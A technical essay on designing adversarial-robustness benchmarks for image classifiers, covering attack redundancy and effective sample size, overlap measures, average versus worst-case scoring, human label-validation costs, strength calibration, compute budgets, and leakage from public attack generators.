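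These figures assume a random sample, but the core attacks were chosen for their diversity. This probably makes the results vary more than they would in a random sample. It may also shift the average, and the standard error doesn't measure that shift.

### When extra attacks repeat the same result

A larger benchmark is little better if its attacks resemble one another. Ten wood textures that differ only in colour, for example, would mostly give the same result.

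Suppose the difference between two models has a standard deviation of σ across the population of attacks. Let ρ be the average correlation between attacks in the benchmark, meaning how strongly any two of them tend to stray from the population average in the same direction. The variance of the benchmark's average, which is the square of its standard error, is then

(σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent attacks would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the effective number of attacks is

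n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose 160 attacks form ten families of 16, attacks in the same family always give identical results, and the families are independent. Each attack matches 15 of the other 159, so ρ is 15/159, or about 0.094. The formula gives 160/16 = 10, which is the number of families.

The effective number falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Average correlation ρ | 8 attacks | 160 attacks | 1,000 attacks | Upper limit |
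|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 160 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 62 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the average correlation between attacks is ρ, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent attacks. At a correlation of 0.1, 160 attacks are equivalent to about 9.5 independent ones, and adding 840 more raises that only to about 9.9. For 160 attacks to be equivalent to at least 80 independent ones, the average correlation would have to be about 0.006 or less.

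Nobody appears to have published this correlation for RenderAttack. Hazra and colleagues call their attacks "structurally diverse", but they don't say in the abstract how they measured diversity. All 160 come from texture graphs, which often use the same nodes, so some correlation is likely.

### Two groups among the core attacks

Even the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA overlap. The main results give accuracies for ten models, which is enough to calculate how strongly models' accuracies under any two attacks correlate. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's accuracy under one attack exactly predicts its accuracy under the other, and 0 would mean that it predicts nothing.

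JPEG, Snow and Wood form one group, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.89. Elastic, Gabor, Glitch and Kaleidoscope form another, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.89. JPEG and Snow have almost no correlation with the second group (−0.15 to 0.08). Wood and Pixel are partly related to both groups. These figures are only indicative because they come from ten models, which Kaufmann and colleagues selected to show the best results and some baselines.

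DINOv2 ranks above the ViT-base in the published results partly because the benchmark has five attacks from one group and three from the other. The ViT-base does better on JPEG, Snow and Wood, and DINOv2 does better on the other five. If the two groups had equal weight, with Pixel counted in the Elastic group, the ViT-base would lead by 2.4 points instead of trailing by 1.9. Adding a hundred new textures that behaved like Wood would shift the score towards the ViT-base without providing new information about either model.

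The 28 correlations average 0.43, but this figure can't be used as ρ in the formula for the effective number, because part of it comes from some models doing better under every attack. An undefended ResNet-50, for instance, does badly under all eight. This agreement is useful evidence about the model rather than a sign that the attacks are redundant.

### Testing whether training against one attack helps with another

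A more direct way to find out whether two attacks overlap is to train a model against one and test it on the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned this into a measure for common corruptions. They train one model on images with corruption c₁, another on images with corruption c₂, and a standard model on clean images. For each model they calculate R, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is

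O = max{ 0, ½ · [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(std)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(std)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(std)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(std)) ] }

where R₂(m₁) is the robustness to c₂ of the model trained on c₁, and std is the standard model. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the right one. Suppose the standard model scores 0.40 on both blur and noise, and training on either corruption raises its own score to 0.80. If training on blur raises the noise score to 0.50 and training on noise raises the blur score to 0.60, the fractions are 0.25 and 0.50, and the overlap is 0.375.

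Laugros and colleagues applied the score to the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably, so the benchmark gives extra weight to robustness against them. Methods for improving robustness had made more progress on the corruptions that overlapped most. One method, ANT, reduced a standard model's relative error by 21 points on three noises, four blurs and pixelation, but by only 5 points on the other seven.

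Laugros and colleagues also found two corruptions that don't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One paints a border around the image, and the other covers a square patch of it. ANT did worse than the standard model on both. They suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there.

For deliberate attacks, the closest equivalent is a 2019 experiment in which Kang and colleagues ran eight attacks on 48 adversarially trained models. One model trained against L2 changes seemed to resist the Elastic attack at small budgets, but tests at large budgets showed that its robustness did not carry over. The same team's earlier *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against one kind of change can make a model weaker against another. The overlapping score is set to zero when the total is negative, which hides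 such harm.

The main drawback of this approach is the training time. Laugros and colleagues trained thirty models for the fifteen corruptions, on two types of network, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. At that rate, training one model for each of 160 attacks would take about eleven weeks, and adversarial training would take several times longer because each training step includes a search.

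### Comparing attacks by the models they defeat

Correlating accuracies across existing models avoids this training. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) combined the two approaches in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They calculated overlapping scores for 40 corruptions and sorted them into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and spatial changes. Across 21 models tested on every corruption, the average correlation was 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and 0.10 between corruptions in different categories. The 40 corruptions therefore reduced to roughly six kinds, so ten families would not be a pessimistic guess for 160 textures.

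This made it possible to test whether the number of corruptions matters more than their variety. Laugros and colleagues assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random from the 40 corruptions and checked how well each predicted the models' loss of accuracy on difficult real photographs. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 models get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings. These are the average correlations:

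| Corruptions in the benchmark | Categories covered | Correlation with ImageNet-A | Correlation with ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.680 | 0.732 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.701 | 0.757 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.707 | 0.763 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.721 | 0.789 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.729 | 0.796 |

Using more corruptions and more varied ones both improved the predictions, but variety helped more. Six corruptions from six categories predicted the results almost as well as twelve from four. For ObjectNet, spreading six corruptions over six categories instead of two raised the correlation by 0.062. Tripling the number of corruptions in each category raised it by only another 0.039.

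This is the best available evidence on the trade-off, but it may not apply to attacks. Optimising the effects in ImageNet-UA reversed the ranking of the models, so optimised attacks could fall into different categories than random corruptions do.

Correlations also depend on the models tested. Two attacks may look alike across a collection of similar models, even though a new type of model would perform differently on them. For example, testing only L∞-trained models would not reveal that DINOv2 is unusually good on Kaleidoscope. One practical advantage of measuring correlations is that running the benchmark on many models already produces the data.

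### Measuring distance in a network's features

A cheaper method looks only at what an attack does to images. Eric Mintun and colleagues at Facebook used it to build ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. In their paper, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe each image change t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a trained classifier:

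f(t) = average over images x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

where h(x) is the list of numbers in that layer for image x. The distance between two changes is the straight-line distance between their values of f. With a layer of only two numbers, a blur might shift the features by (2.0, 0) on average, motion blur by (1.8, 0.3), and a brightness change by (−0.5, 1.5). The two blurs would then be 0.36 apart, while the first blur and the brightness change would be 2.9 apart.

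To test whether this distance predicts errors, Mintun and colleagues trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic image changes. For each of fifteen corruptions, they measured the distance to the nearest training change and how many errors the model made on the corruption. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for twelve of the corruptions. Models did better on corruptions that resembled a training change, even if they had not trained on the corruption itself.

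They then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were most unlike ImageNet-C, with severities adjusted so that an ordinary model found the two sets about equally hard. Here are the error rates for some training methods:

| Training method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
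| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, almost tied with AugMix on ImageNet-C but fell behind AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet on the new benchmark. Ten well-chosen corruptions were enough to show that much of its advantage came from resembling the old test. But having so few also made the new benchmark's results fragile. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been no better than standard training.

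Mintun and colleagues compare a set of corruptions to a dataset in which each corruption is one example, and they call the effective size of that dataset "tiny". They recommend keeping some corruptions hidden from developers, as machine learning researchers do with test images.

The distance predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness. It also put two similar kinds of noise far apart, perhaps because one adds bright pixels and the other dark ones. With an optimised attack such as PGD, which changes each photograph differently, the effects could partly cancel out in the average, and the result would depend on which model was attacked. A benchmark builder could compare unoptimised versions instead, but these may not overlap in the same way as optimised ones.

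### Choosing from a large generated set

No one appears to have published any of these measures for a collection of hundreds of generated attacks. Mintun and colleagues came closest when they used feature distance on their 512 combinations, but those were random changes for training, built from only nine basic ones.

Feature distance would be the easiest to apply to RenderAttack. With 100 photographs per attack, computing features for 160 unoptimised textures would take about 16,000 passes through one network. A graphics processor can do that in minutes, excluding the time to draw the textures. Correlating accuracies would require a full benchmark run on many models. Training against each attack would take the most computation, but it could be reserved for pairs of attacks that the other two measures don't clearly separate or match.

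A builder could then keep only the generated attacks that differ from one another, as Mintun and colleagues did when they reduced 30 corruptions to ten. Automatic generation would be useful here even if most of the attacks proved redundant, because a large pool is more likely to contain a few unusual ones. But the selected attacks would no longer be a random sample of the repository.

### Averaging or taking the worst attack

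The number of attacks also has different effects depending on how a benchmark combines them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, distinguish two error rates for n perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ:

average error = (1/n) · Σ error(f; Sᵢ)

worst-case error = error(f; S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

Under the worst-case error, a model gets credit for an image only if every attack on it fails. AutoAttack uses the same rule, but here the attacks make different kinds of change. Suppose two attacks each leave a model with 50% accuracy. The average accuracy is 50% regardless of which images each attack succeeds on. The worst-case accuracy is 50% if both attacks fool the model on the same images, but 0% if each succeeds exactly where the other fails.

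Tramèr and Boneh consider the average better for showing trade-offs between kinds of change and the worst case more natural for security, since a real attacker would use whatever works. Their results for CIFAR-10 models show how far apart the two can be:

| Training | Average accuracy, L∞ and L1 | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 44.9 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 60.0 | 53.1 |
| Whichever of the two is worse for each image | 64.1 | 61.1 |

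An attacker who could also make L1 changes would fool the L∞-trained model on more than four images in five, even though its average looks respectable. For the model trained on both, the two scores are close, so most images that withstand one attack also withstand the other.

As a benchmark grows, the average score settles towards a stable value, but redundant attacks can distort it. If someone added nine near-copies of JPEG to the eight core attacks, DINOv2's average would fall from 27.7 to 20.6 and the ViT-base's would rise from 25.8 to 40.0. The copies would have almost no effect on a worst-case score, because they would fool the models on images where JPEG had already fooled them.

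A worst-case score has the opposite weakness, because small losses accumulate. If each of 160 attacks fools a model on 1% of the images that survived the earlier attacks, only 20% of the images remain at the end. Worst-case scores from benchmarks of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A single faulty attack can also ruin the result. A texture thick enough to hide the object would push every model's worst-case accuracy towards zero, but would change an average over 160 attacks by at most 0.6 points. Worst-case scoring on a large generated set therefore requires a careful check of every attack, while averaging requires more attention to redundancy.

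Kaufmann and colleagues don't report which images each attack fooled, so nobody can calculate worst-case scores from their published accuracies. A model's worst-case score can't exceed its lowest accuracy under any single attack, which is 14.2% for DINOv2 and 8.1% for the ViT-base.

Even a worst-case score doesn't cover attackers who combine changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model against both L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image, but fell to 56.0% when the attacker could split the budget between both kinds. With 160 attacks there are 12,720 possible pairs, so a benchmark could test only a few of them.

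### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard for CIFAR-10 models, is the largest benchmark to report both types of summary. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. They count each combination of kind and strength as a separate attack, which gives 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations.

The nine kinds are L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, two JPEG attacks, Elastic, another warping attack called StAdv, a colour attack, and one that limits how much the image changes, as measured by a neural network. Using one attack at twenty strengths still tests only one kind of change, and several of the nine are closely related, so the effective number is at most nine and probably lower.

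Dai and colleagues score each attack with a competitiveness ratio, which resembles the UAR score of 2019 but covers one strength at a time:

CR = 100 · (model's accuracy under the attack) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against it)

One leaderboard uses the average ratio over all 180 attacks, and the other uses the lowest. The lowest ratio comes from the single attack a model handles worst, so it is a milder test than letting the attacker choose a different attack for each image.

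The best average was 67.76, but no model's lowest ratio was above 3.30. That means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Dai and colleagues conclude that robustness to the worst attack is still a major unsolved problem. However, the 3.30 is partly due to the very strong settings they included, since a single attack at a single strength is enough to determine the lowest ratio.

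The two summaries also favoured different models. The top three by lowest ratio ranked fourth to sixth by average and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. In a separate experiment, the average rose during training while the lowest ratio fell. Dai and colleagues traced the fall to the Elastic attack, because the lowest ratio had improved for every other kind of attack. A developer watching only one of the summaries would have continued or stopped training depending on which one it was.

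Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the Lp tests, to save time. They did not extend the leaderboard to ImageNet, because running so many evaluations on large images took too much computation.

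## What automation does not pay for

Designing attacks automatically does not reduce the computation needed to run them, which limited MultiRobustBench to small images. Someone must also check that people can still recognise the altered images, set the attacks to comparable strengths, stop developers from training on them, and get permission to use the artists' graphs. Some of these tasks grow with every attack added, while others barely change.

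### Checking that the label survives

An attack is valid only if the altered image still shows what its label says. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this by paying people to label attacked images from 200 ImageNet classes. Four raters saw each image, and the majority decided. They could pick a class from a list or mark the image as too corrupted. The table gives the results in percent. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a small ConvNeXt-V2 classified images altered to fool a ResNet-50:

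| Images | People: correct | People: corrupted or ambiguous | ConvNeXt-V2: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4 | 4.2 | 82.1 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 | 77.1 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 | 66.5 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 | 60.0 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 | 73.6 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 | 69.0 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 | 65.2 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 | 54.0 |

People's reported average accuracy on attacked images is 91.2%, although the figures for the eight attacks average 90.8%. Seven of the attacks lowered people's accuracy by at most about five points. Glitch lowered it by fifteen, mostly because people marked about one image in six as too corrupted. One of eight attacks built and tuned by specialists has this problem, so a collection of 160 converted textures probably contains quite a few that do.

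The test may also make the attacks look better than they are, because the raters got help that a classifier doesn't get. They were told that one of the listed labels was in the image and were asked to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary.

Kaufmann and colleagues paid $0.05 per label, and a label took about four seconds, which comes to $45 an hour. They don't say how many images they used, but every percentage for a single attack is a multiple of 0.2, which fits 500 images each. On that assumption, checking one attack costs $100 in fees. At the same rates, larger checks would cost:

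| Check | Labels | Fees | Rating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attacks, 500 images each | 16,000 | $800 | 18 hours |
| 160 attacks, 100 images each | 64,000 | $3,200 | 71 hours |
| 160 attacks, 500 images each | 320,000 | $16,000 | 356 hours |
| 160 attacks, 500 images each, at three distortion levels | 960,000 | $48,000 | 1,067 hours |

A funded laboratory can afford this, but the cost is proportional to the number of attacks. The builder also pays for rejected candidates, so rejecting half of them doubles the cost of each attack kept.

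Using fewer images saves money but leads to more mistakes. Suppose a builder keeps an attack if people label at least 85 of 100 images correctly. An attack as damaging as Glitch, where people's true accuracy is 80%, would pass about 13% of the time. An acceptable attack, where true accuracy is 90%, would fail about 4% of the time, so a builder would discard about six of 160 such attacks. Testing 500 images with the same 85% threshold makes both errors rare. A sensible compromise is to start with 100 images and buy more labels only for attacks that score near the threshold.

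Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, used a check that took less human work. Some of their attacks cover photographs with semi-transparent patterns of polygons, which a program can generate from the number of sides, the number of polygons in each row, the number of nested copies and a colour scheme. They showed people only the pattern that had fooled some of the models most often. Six people labelled 25 images at each opacity and got 93.3% right at the highest opacity.

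With this method, the cost depends on the number of attack families rather than the number of attacks. But the pattern that fools models most often may not be the hardest for people. The images also came from only ten visually distinct classes, so the task was easier than telling 200 classes apart.

In another of their attacks, Zimmerli and colleagues used detection software to cut objects out of photographs, then placed them on new backgrounds. They reviewed the cut-outs by hand and accepted 3,378 from 120 classes, which contain 6,000 validation photographs in total. Removing objects that were too small or too large left 2,055. Automation produced the images quickly, but people still had to inspect thousands of them.

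### Using another model as the judge

A vision model could label the images for almost nothing, but it may have the same weaknesses that the benchmark is supposed to find. Glitch was the most damaging attack for both people and the ConvNeXt-V2 in the table, but the model's second-worst result was on Kaleidoscope, which gave people little trouble. If a builder used the model to remove unrecognisable images, it would reject 40% of the Kaleidoscope images. People failed on only 7%, so most of the rejected images would be valid.

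Removing the images the judge gets wrong would also inflate the scores of models that resemble the judge. Suppose people recognise 90 of 100 attacked images, which makes those 90 valid. Of the 90, the judge recognises 60 and the tested model recognises 20, so the model's accuracy on valid images is 20/90, or 22%. If the judge recognises all 20 of the model's images, removing the judge's errors raises the model's accuracy to 20/60, or 33%. A model that succeeds on different images from the judge would gain less, or its score would fall.

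A judge can also err by approving an image that no person could label. For example, it might recognise a boat from the surrounding water even after a texture has hidden the boat. Automatic measures of how different two images look don't fully solve this problem, because some, including the one used in perceptual adversarial training, rely on a classifier's internal activations.

A safer method is to accept the images that the judge recognises and send the rest to people. If the judge recognised 60% of the images, fees for the full check of 160 attacks would fall from $16,000 to $6,400. People should also label a sample of the accepted images, to catch cases where the judge guessed from the background. A stronger judge would reduce the cost further, but the builder would need human labels to measure its accuracy.

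### Making the attacks equally strong

Textures that are each recognisable at one setting can still differ in severity. Giving every graph the same budget for parameter changes would not make them equally severe, because the same change affects some parameters far more than others. For example, a node might turn noise values above a threshold nearly white and those below it nearly black. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving the threshold by 0.05 changes 5% of the pixels. If they all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the same move can change half of them.

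The hand-built attacks have this problem too. At the medium level, Glitch confuses people far more than JPEG does, yet both count equally towards UA2.

One solution, which Kang and colleagues used in 2019, is to calibrate attack sizes with adversarially trained models. For each attack, they started at the largest size at which such a model did about as well as on unaltered images, and stopped at the size where its accuracy fell below 25% or the images confused people. For the Gabor attack, this gave ten sizes from 6.25 to 3,200, each double the one before. From the 210 possible sets of six sizes, they chose the one whose accuracies were closest to those for L∞.

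As a smaller example of the matching, suppose trained models keep 85%, 60% and 20% accuracy at three L∞ sizes, and 86%, 82%, 64%, 35% and 18% at five sizes of a new attack. The best match is the three sizes with 86%, 64% and 18% accuracy, for a total difference of 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 points. The arithmetic is trivial, but the training takes a lot of compute, because 160 attacks with six trained models each would need 960 models.

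A builder could avoid the training by running each attack on a fixed set of existing models and adjusting the attack's budget until the models' average accuracy is 50%. With five models, five trial budgets and 100 images at 100 steps each, this takes 250,000 gradient steps per attack, or 40 million for 160 attacks. This adjustment needs no human work and has to be done only once.

However, the result depends on which models are on the panel. L∞-trained models tend to resist JPEG well, so a panel of them would give JPEG a large budget, which would put models with other strengths at a disadvantage. Setting every attack to the same difficulty also hides which attacks are most dangerous.

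The other option is to give each attack the largest budget at which people still label, say, 90% of the images correctly. Attacks could then differ in how much they damage models, which is useful to know. But people would have to label images at several budgets for each attack, so the fees would be closer to $48,000 than to $16,000.

### How much computation 160 attacks need

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs. At 100 gradient steps per photograph, running one attack on all of them takes 5 million steps for each model tested. Eight attacks take 40 million steps, and 160 take 800 million.

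Most of this computation is unnecessary if the aim is an average score. Let n be the number of attacks, m the number of randomly chosen photographs for each attack, p the model's average accuracy, and σ the standard deviation of its accuracy between attacks. If the attacks are independent, the standard error of the average score is approximately

√( σ²/n + p(1 − p)/(n·m) )

The first term comes from having a limited number of attacks, and the second from having a limited number of photographs. Take p as 30% and σ as 15 points, which is between the values for DINOv2 and the L∞-trained ViT-base:

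| Attacks | Photographs per attack | Gradient steps per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50,000 | 40 million | 5.3 points |
| 160 | 50,000 | 800 million | 1.19 points |
| 160 | 1,000 | 16 million | 1.19 points |
| 160 | 100 | 1.6 million | 1.24 points |
| 160 | 10 | 160,000 | 1.65 points |

With 100 photographs per attack, the large benchmark needs one twenty-fifth as much computation as the full eight-attack test and gives a much more precise average. Redundancy among the attacks would reduce this advantage. Small samples are also unsuitable for measuring accuracy under a single attack, where a result of 30% would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and for computing a worst-case score, which requires running every attack on the same photographs.

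Subsampling helps less if drawing the texture takes longer than running the classifier. Li and colleagues measured an average of 150 milliseconds for production-grade graphs. At that speed, 1.6 million steps would take almost three days on one graphics processor, and 800 million nearly four years. The mit-gfx notes on DiffMat recommend at least 16 gigabytes of graphics memory for optimising such materials.

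ViewFool, an attack that searches for camera angles from which a classifier misidentifies an object, shows how much computing time rendering can take. It first trains a neural network to draw the object from any angle, which takes about 6.5 hours per object on one GPU. The search for misleading angles takes another 4.5 hours. For the 100 objects in the experiments, the total is about 1,100 hours, or 46 days, for a single classifier. All the experiments, including variations of the method and tests on real objects, took about 500 GPU days. The ViewFool paper attributes the long running time to slow rendering and a search that needs many queries.

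They therefore saved 10,000 of the resulting images as a fixed test set, so testing another classifier requires only one pass per image. *ImageNet-Patch* similarly optimised a set of patches once against several models, pasted them onto ImageNet photographs at random positions and angles, and tested 127 models on the results.

RenderAttack's textures could be saved and reused in the same way, so they would need to be optimised only once, however many models were tested. But a fixed image shows only whether an attack made for other models also works on a new one. Such attacks are usually much weaker than ones optimised against the new model itself, so a saved test set can make that model look much more robust than it is.

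### Training on the generator

The rule against training on a benchmark's own attacks is easy to follow when there are only six, and Kang and colleagues encouraged developers to train on other attacks. But if a public generator produces the benchmark's attacks, a developer can follow the rule and still train on thousands of attacks that closely resemble those in the test.

Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs, half of them covered with a single pattern of triangles, then tested it on a pattern of hexagons at twice the opacity, using photographs from the ten classes in the human study. The fine-tuned model got 87.2% right, compared with 26.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 93.3% for people. If the triangles had been public and the hexagons part of a secret test, keeping the hexagons secret would have done little to stop a model trained on the triangles from scoring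 well.

They also fine-tuned a second model on the same pattern in two colour schemes, and a third on patterns drawn at random from 96 combinations of shape, arrangement and colour. All three models did well on new shapes. Patterns of pentagons and twenty-sided polygons fooled the models on fewer than 16% of the images they had classified correctly, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Rotating the pattern by 45 degrees made little difference.

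The models were less robust to new colours than to new shapes. All three did worse on a colour scheme they had not trained on, although the two trained on two schemes did better than the third. Variety in training helped, and the model trained on 96 combinations beat the others by 18% on patterns that were new in every respect. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

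These patterns are fixed rather than optimised against a particular model, so the results may be too optimistic for attacks like RenderAttack's. Results for attacks that involve a search are less encouraging. *Strike With a Pose* (Alcorn, 2019) reports that adversarial training with misleading poses did not help classifiers much with new objects of the same class, and suggests that many more objects might be needed. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training also barely helped in the 2019 study by Kang and colleagues.

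Zimmerli and colleagues also measured how robustness changes with the amount of ordinary training data. Across 36 models, attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in training images, so each additional image helped less. Larger datasets usually go with larger models, and after controlling for model size the gain per tenfold increase was only about 0.5 points. These figures are for ordinary photographs, not attack patterns, so they can't predict the effect of training on thousands of generated attacks. No published experiment appears to increase the number of training attacks step by step and test on unrelated attacks.

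A benchmark builder can guard against training on near copies by holding out whole families of graphs. Suppose the 160 attacks form ten families of 16, and the builder wants to keep 32 secret. If the 32 are chosen at random, each secret attack has on average 12 of its 15 relatives in the public set. Keeping two whole families secret hides the same number of attacks but leaves none of their relatives public. The polygon results suggest defining families by differences that training does not easily generalize across, such as colour, instead of by material names.

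However, two families provide little more information than two independent attacks. With the standard deviation of 15 points used above, the standard error of the secret score would be about 11 points. A researcher who wants to evaluate a training method rather than one finished model can train ten versions, each without one of the families, and test each version on the family it has not seen. This uses all ten families but takes ten training runs.

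Secret attacks also need an organiser to run them. Because the attacks need gradients, developers would have to hand over their networks, as they normally do for RobustBench. Developers who submit many versions could gradually tune them to the secret set using only the scores, so the organiser would have to replace the attacks from time to time. Automatic generation helps most with this replacement. A new hand-built attack would take most of the work described earlier, while replacing 32 generated ones might cost $3,200 in rating fees, plus the computation for calibration, if unused families are still available.

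### Permissions and proprietary software

The work of getting permission depends mainly on how many licences cover the graphs. One agreement with a large library could cover thousands of graphs, while those from individual artists might each need a separate check. Licence terms also vary. BlenderKit, which supplied the objects for ViewFool, has a royalty-free licence that allows commercial use without naming the artist but forbids reselling an object in its original form. The licence for Adobe's community collection kept Belouadi and colleagues from training on its graphs. Hazra and colleagues don't say in their abstract which repositories their 160 graphs came from or what the licences allow.

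Commercial use of DiffMat, the conversion software, is banned, so a company that wanted to test its products with converted graphs would need other software or a separate agreement. To avoid compatibility problems, mit-gfx recommends installing the latest version of the Adobe software that DiffMat needs, so a benchmark may need maintenance even if nobody adds an attack.

A builder could use Adobe's software once to draw the patterns that DiffMat can't generate, and distribute them with the benchmark if the licences allow it. Users would then not need the software, and they would all start from identical patterns. But attacks couldn't change the settings of the generators that drew those patterns.
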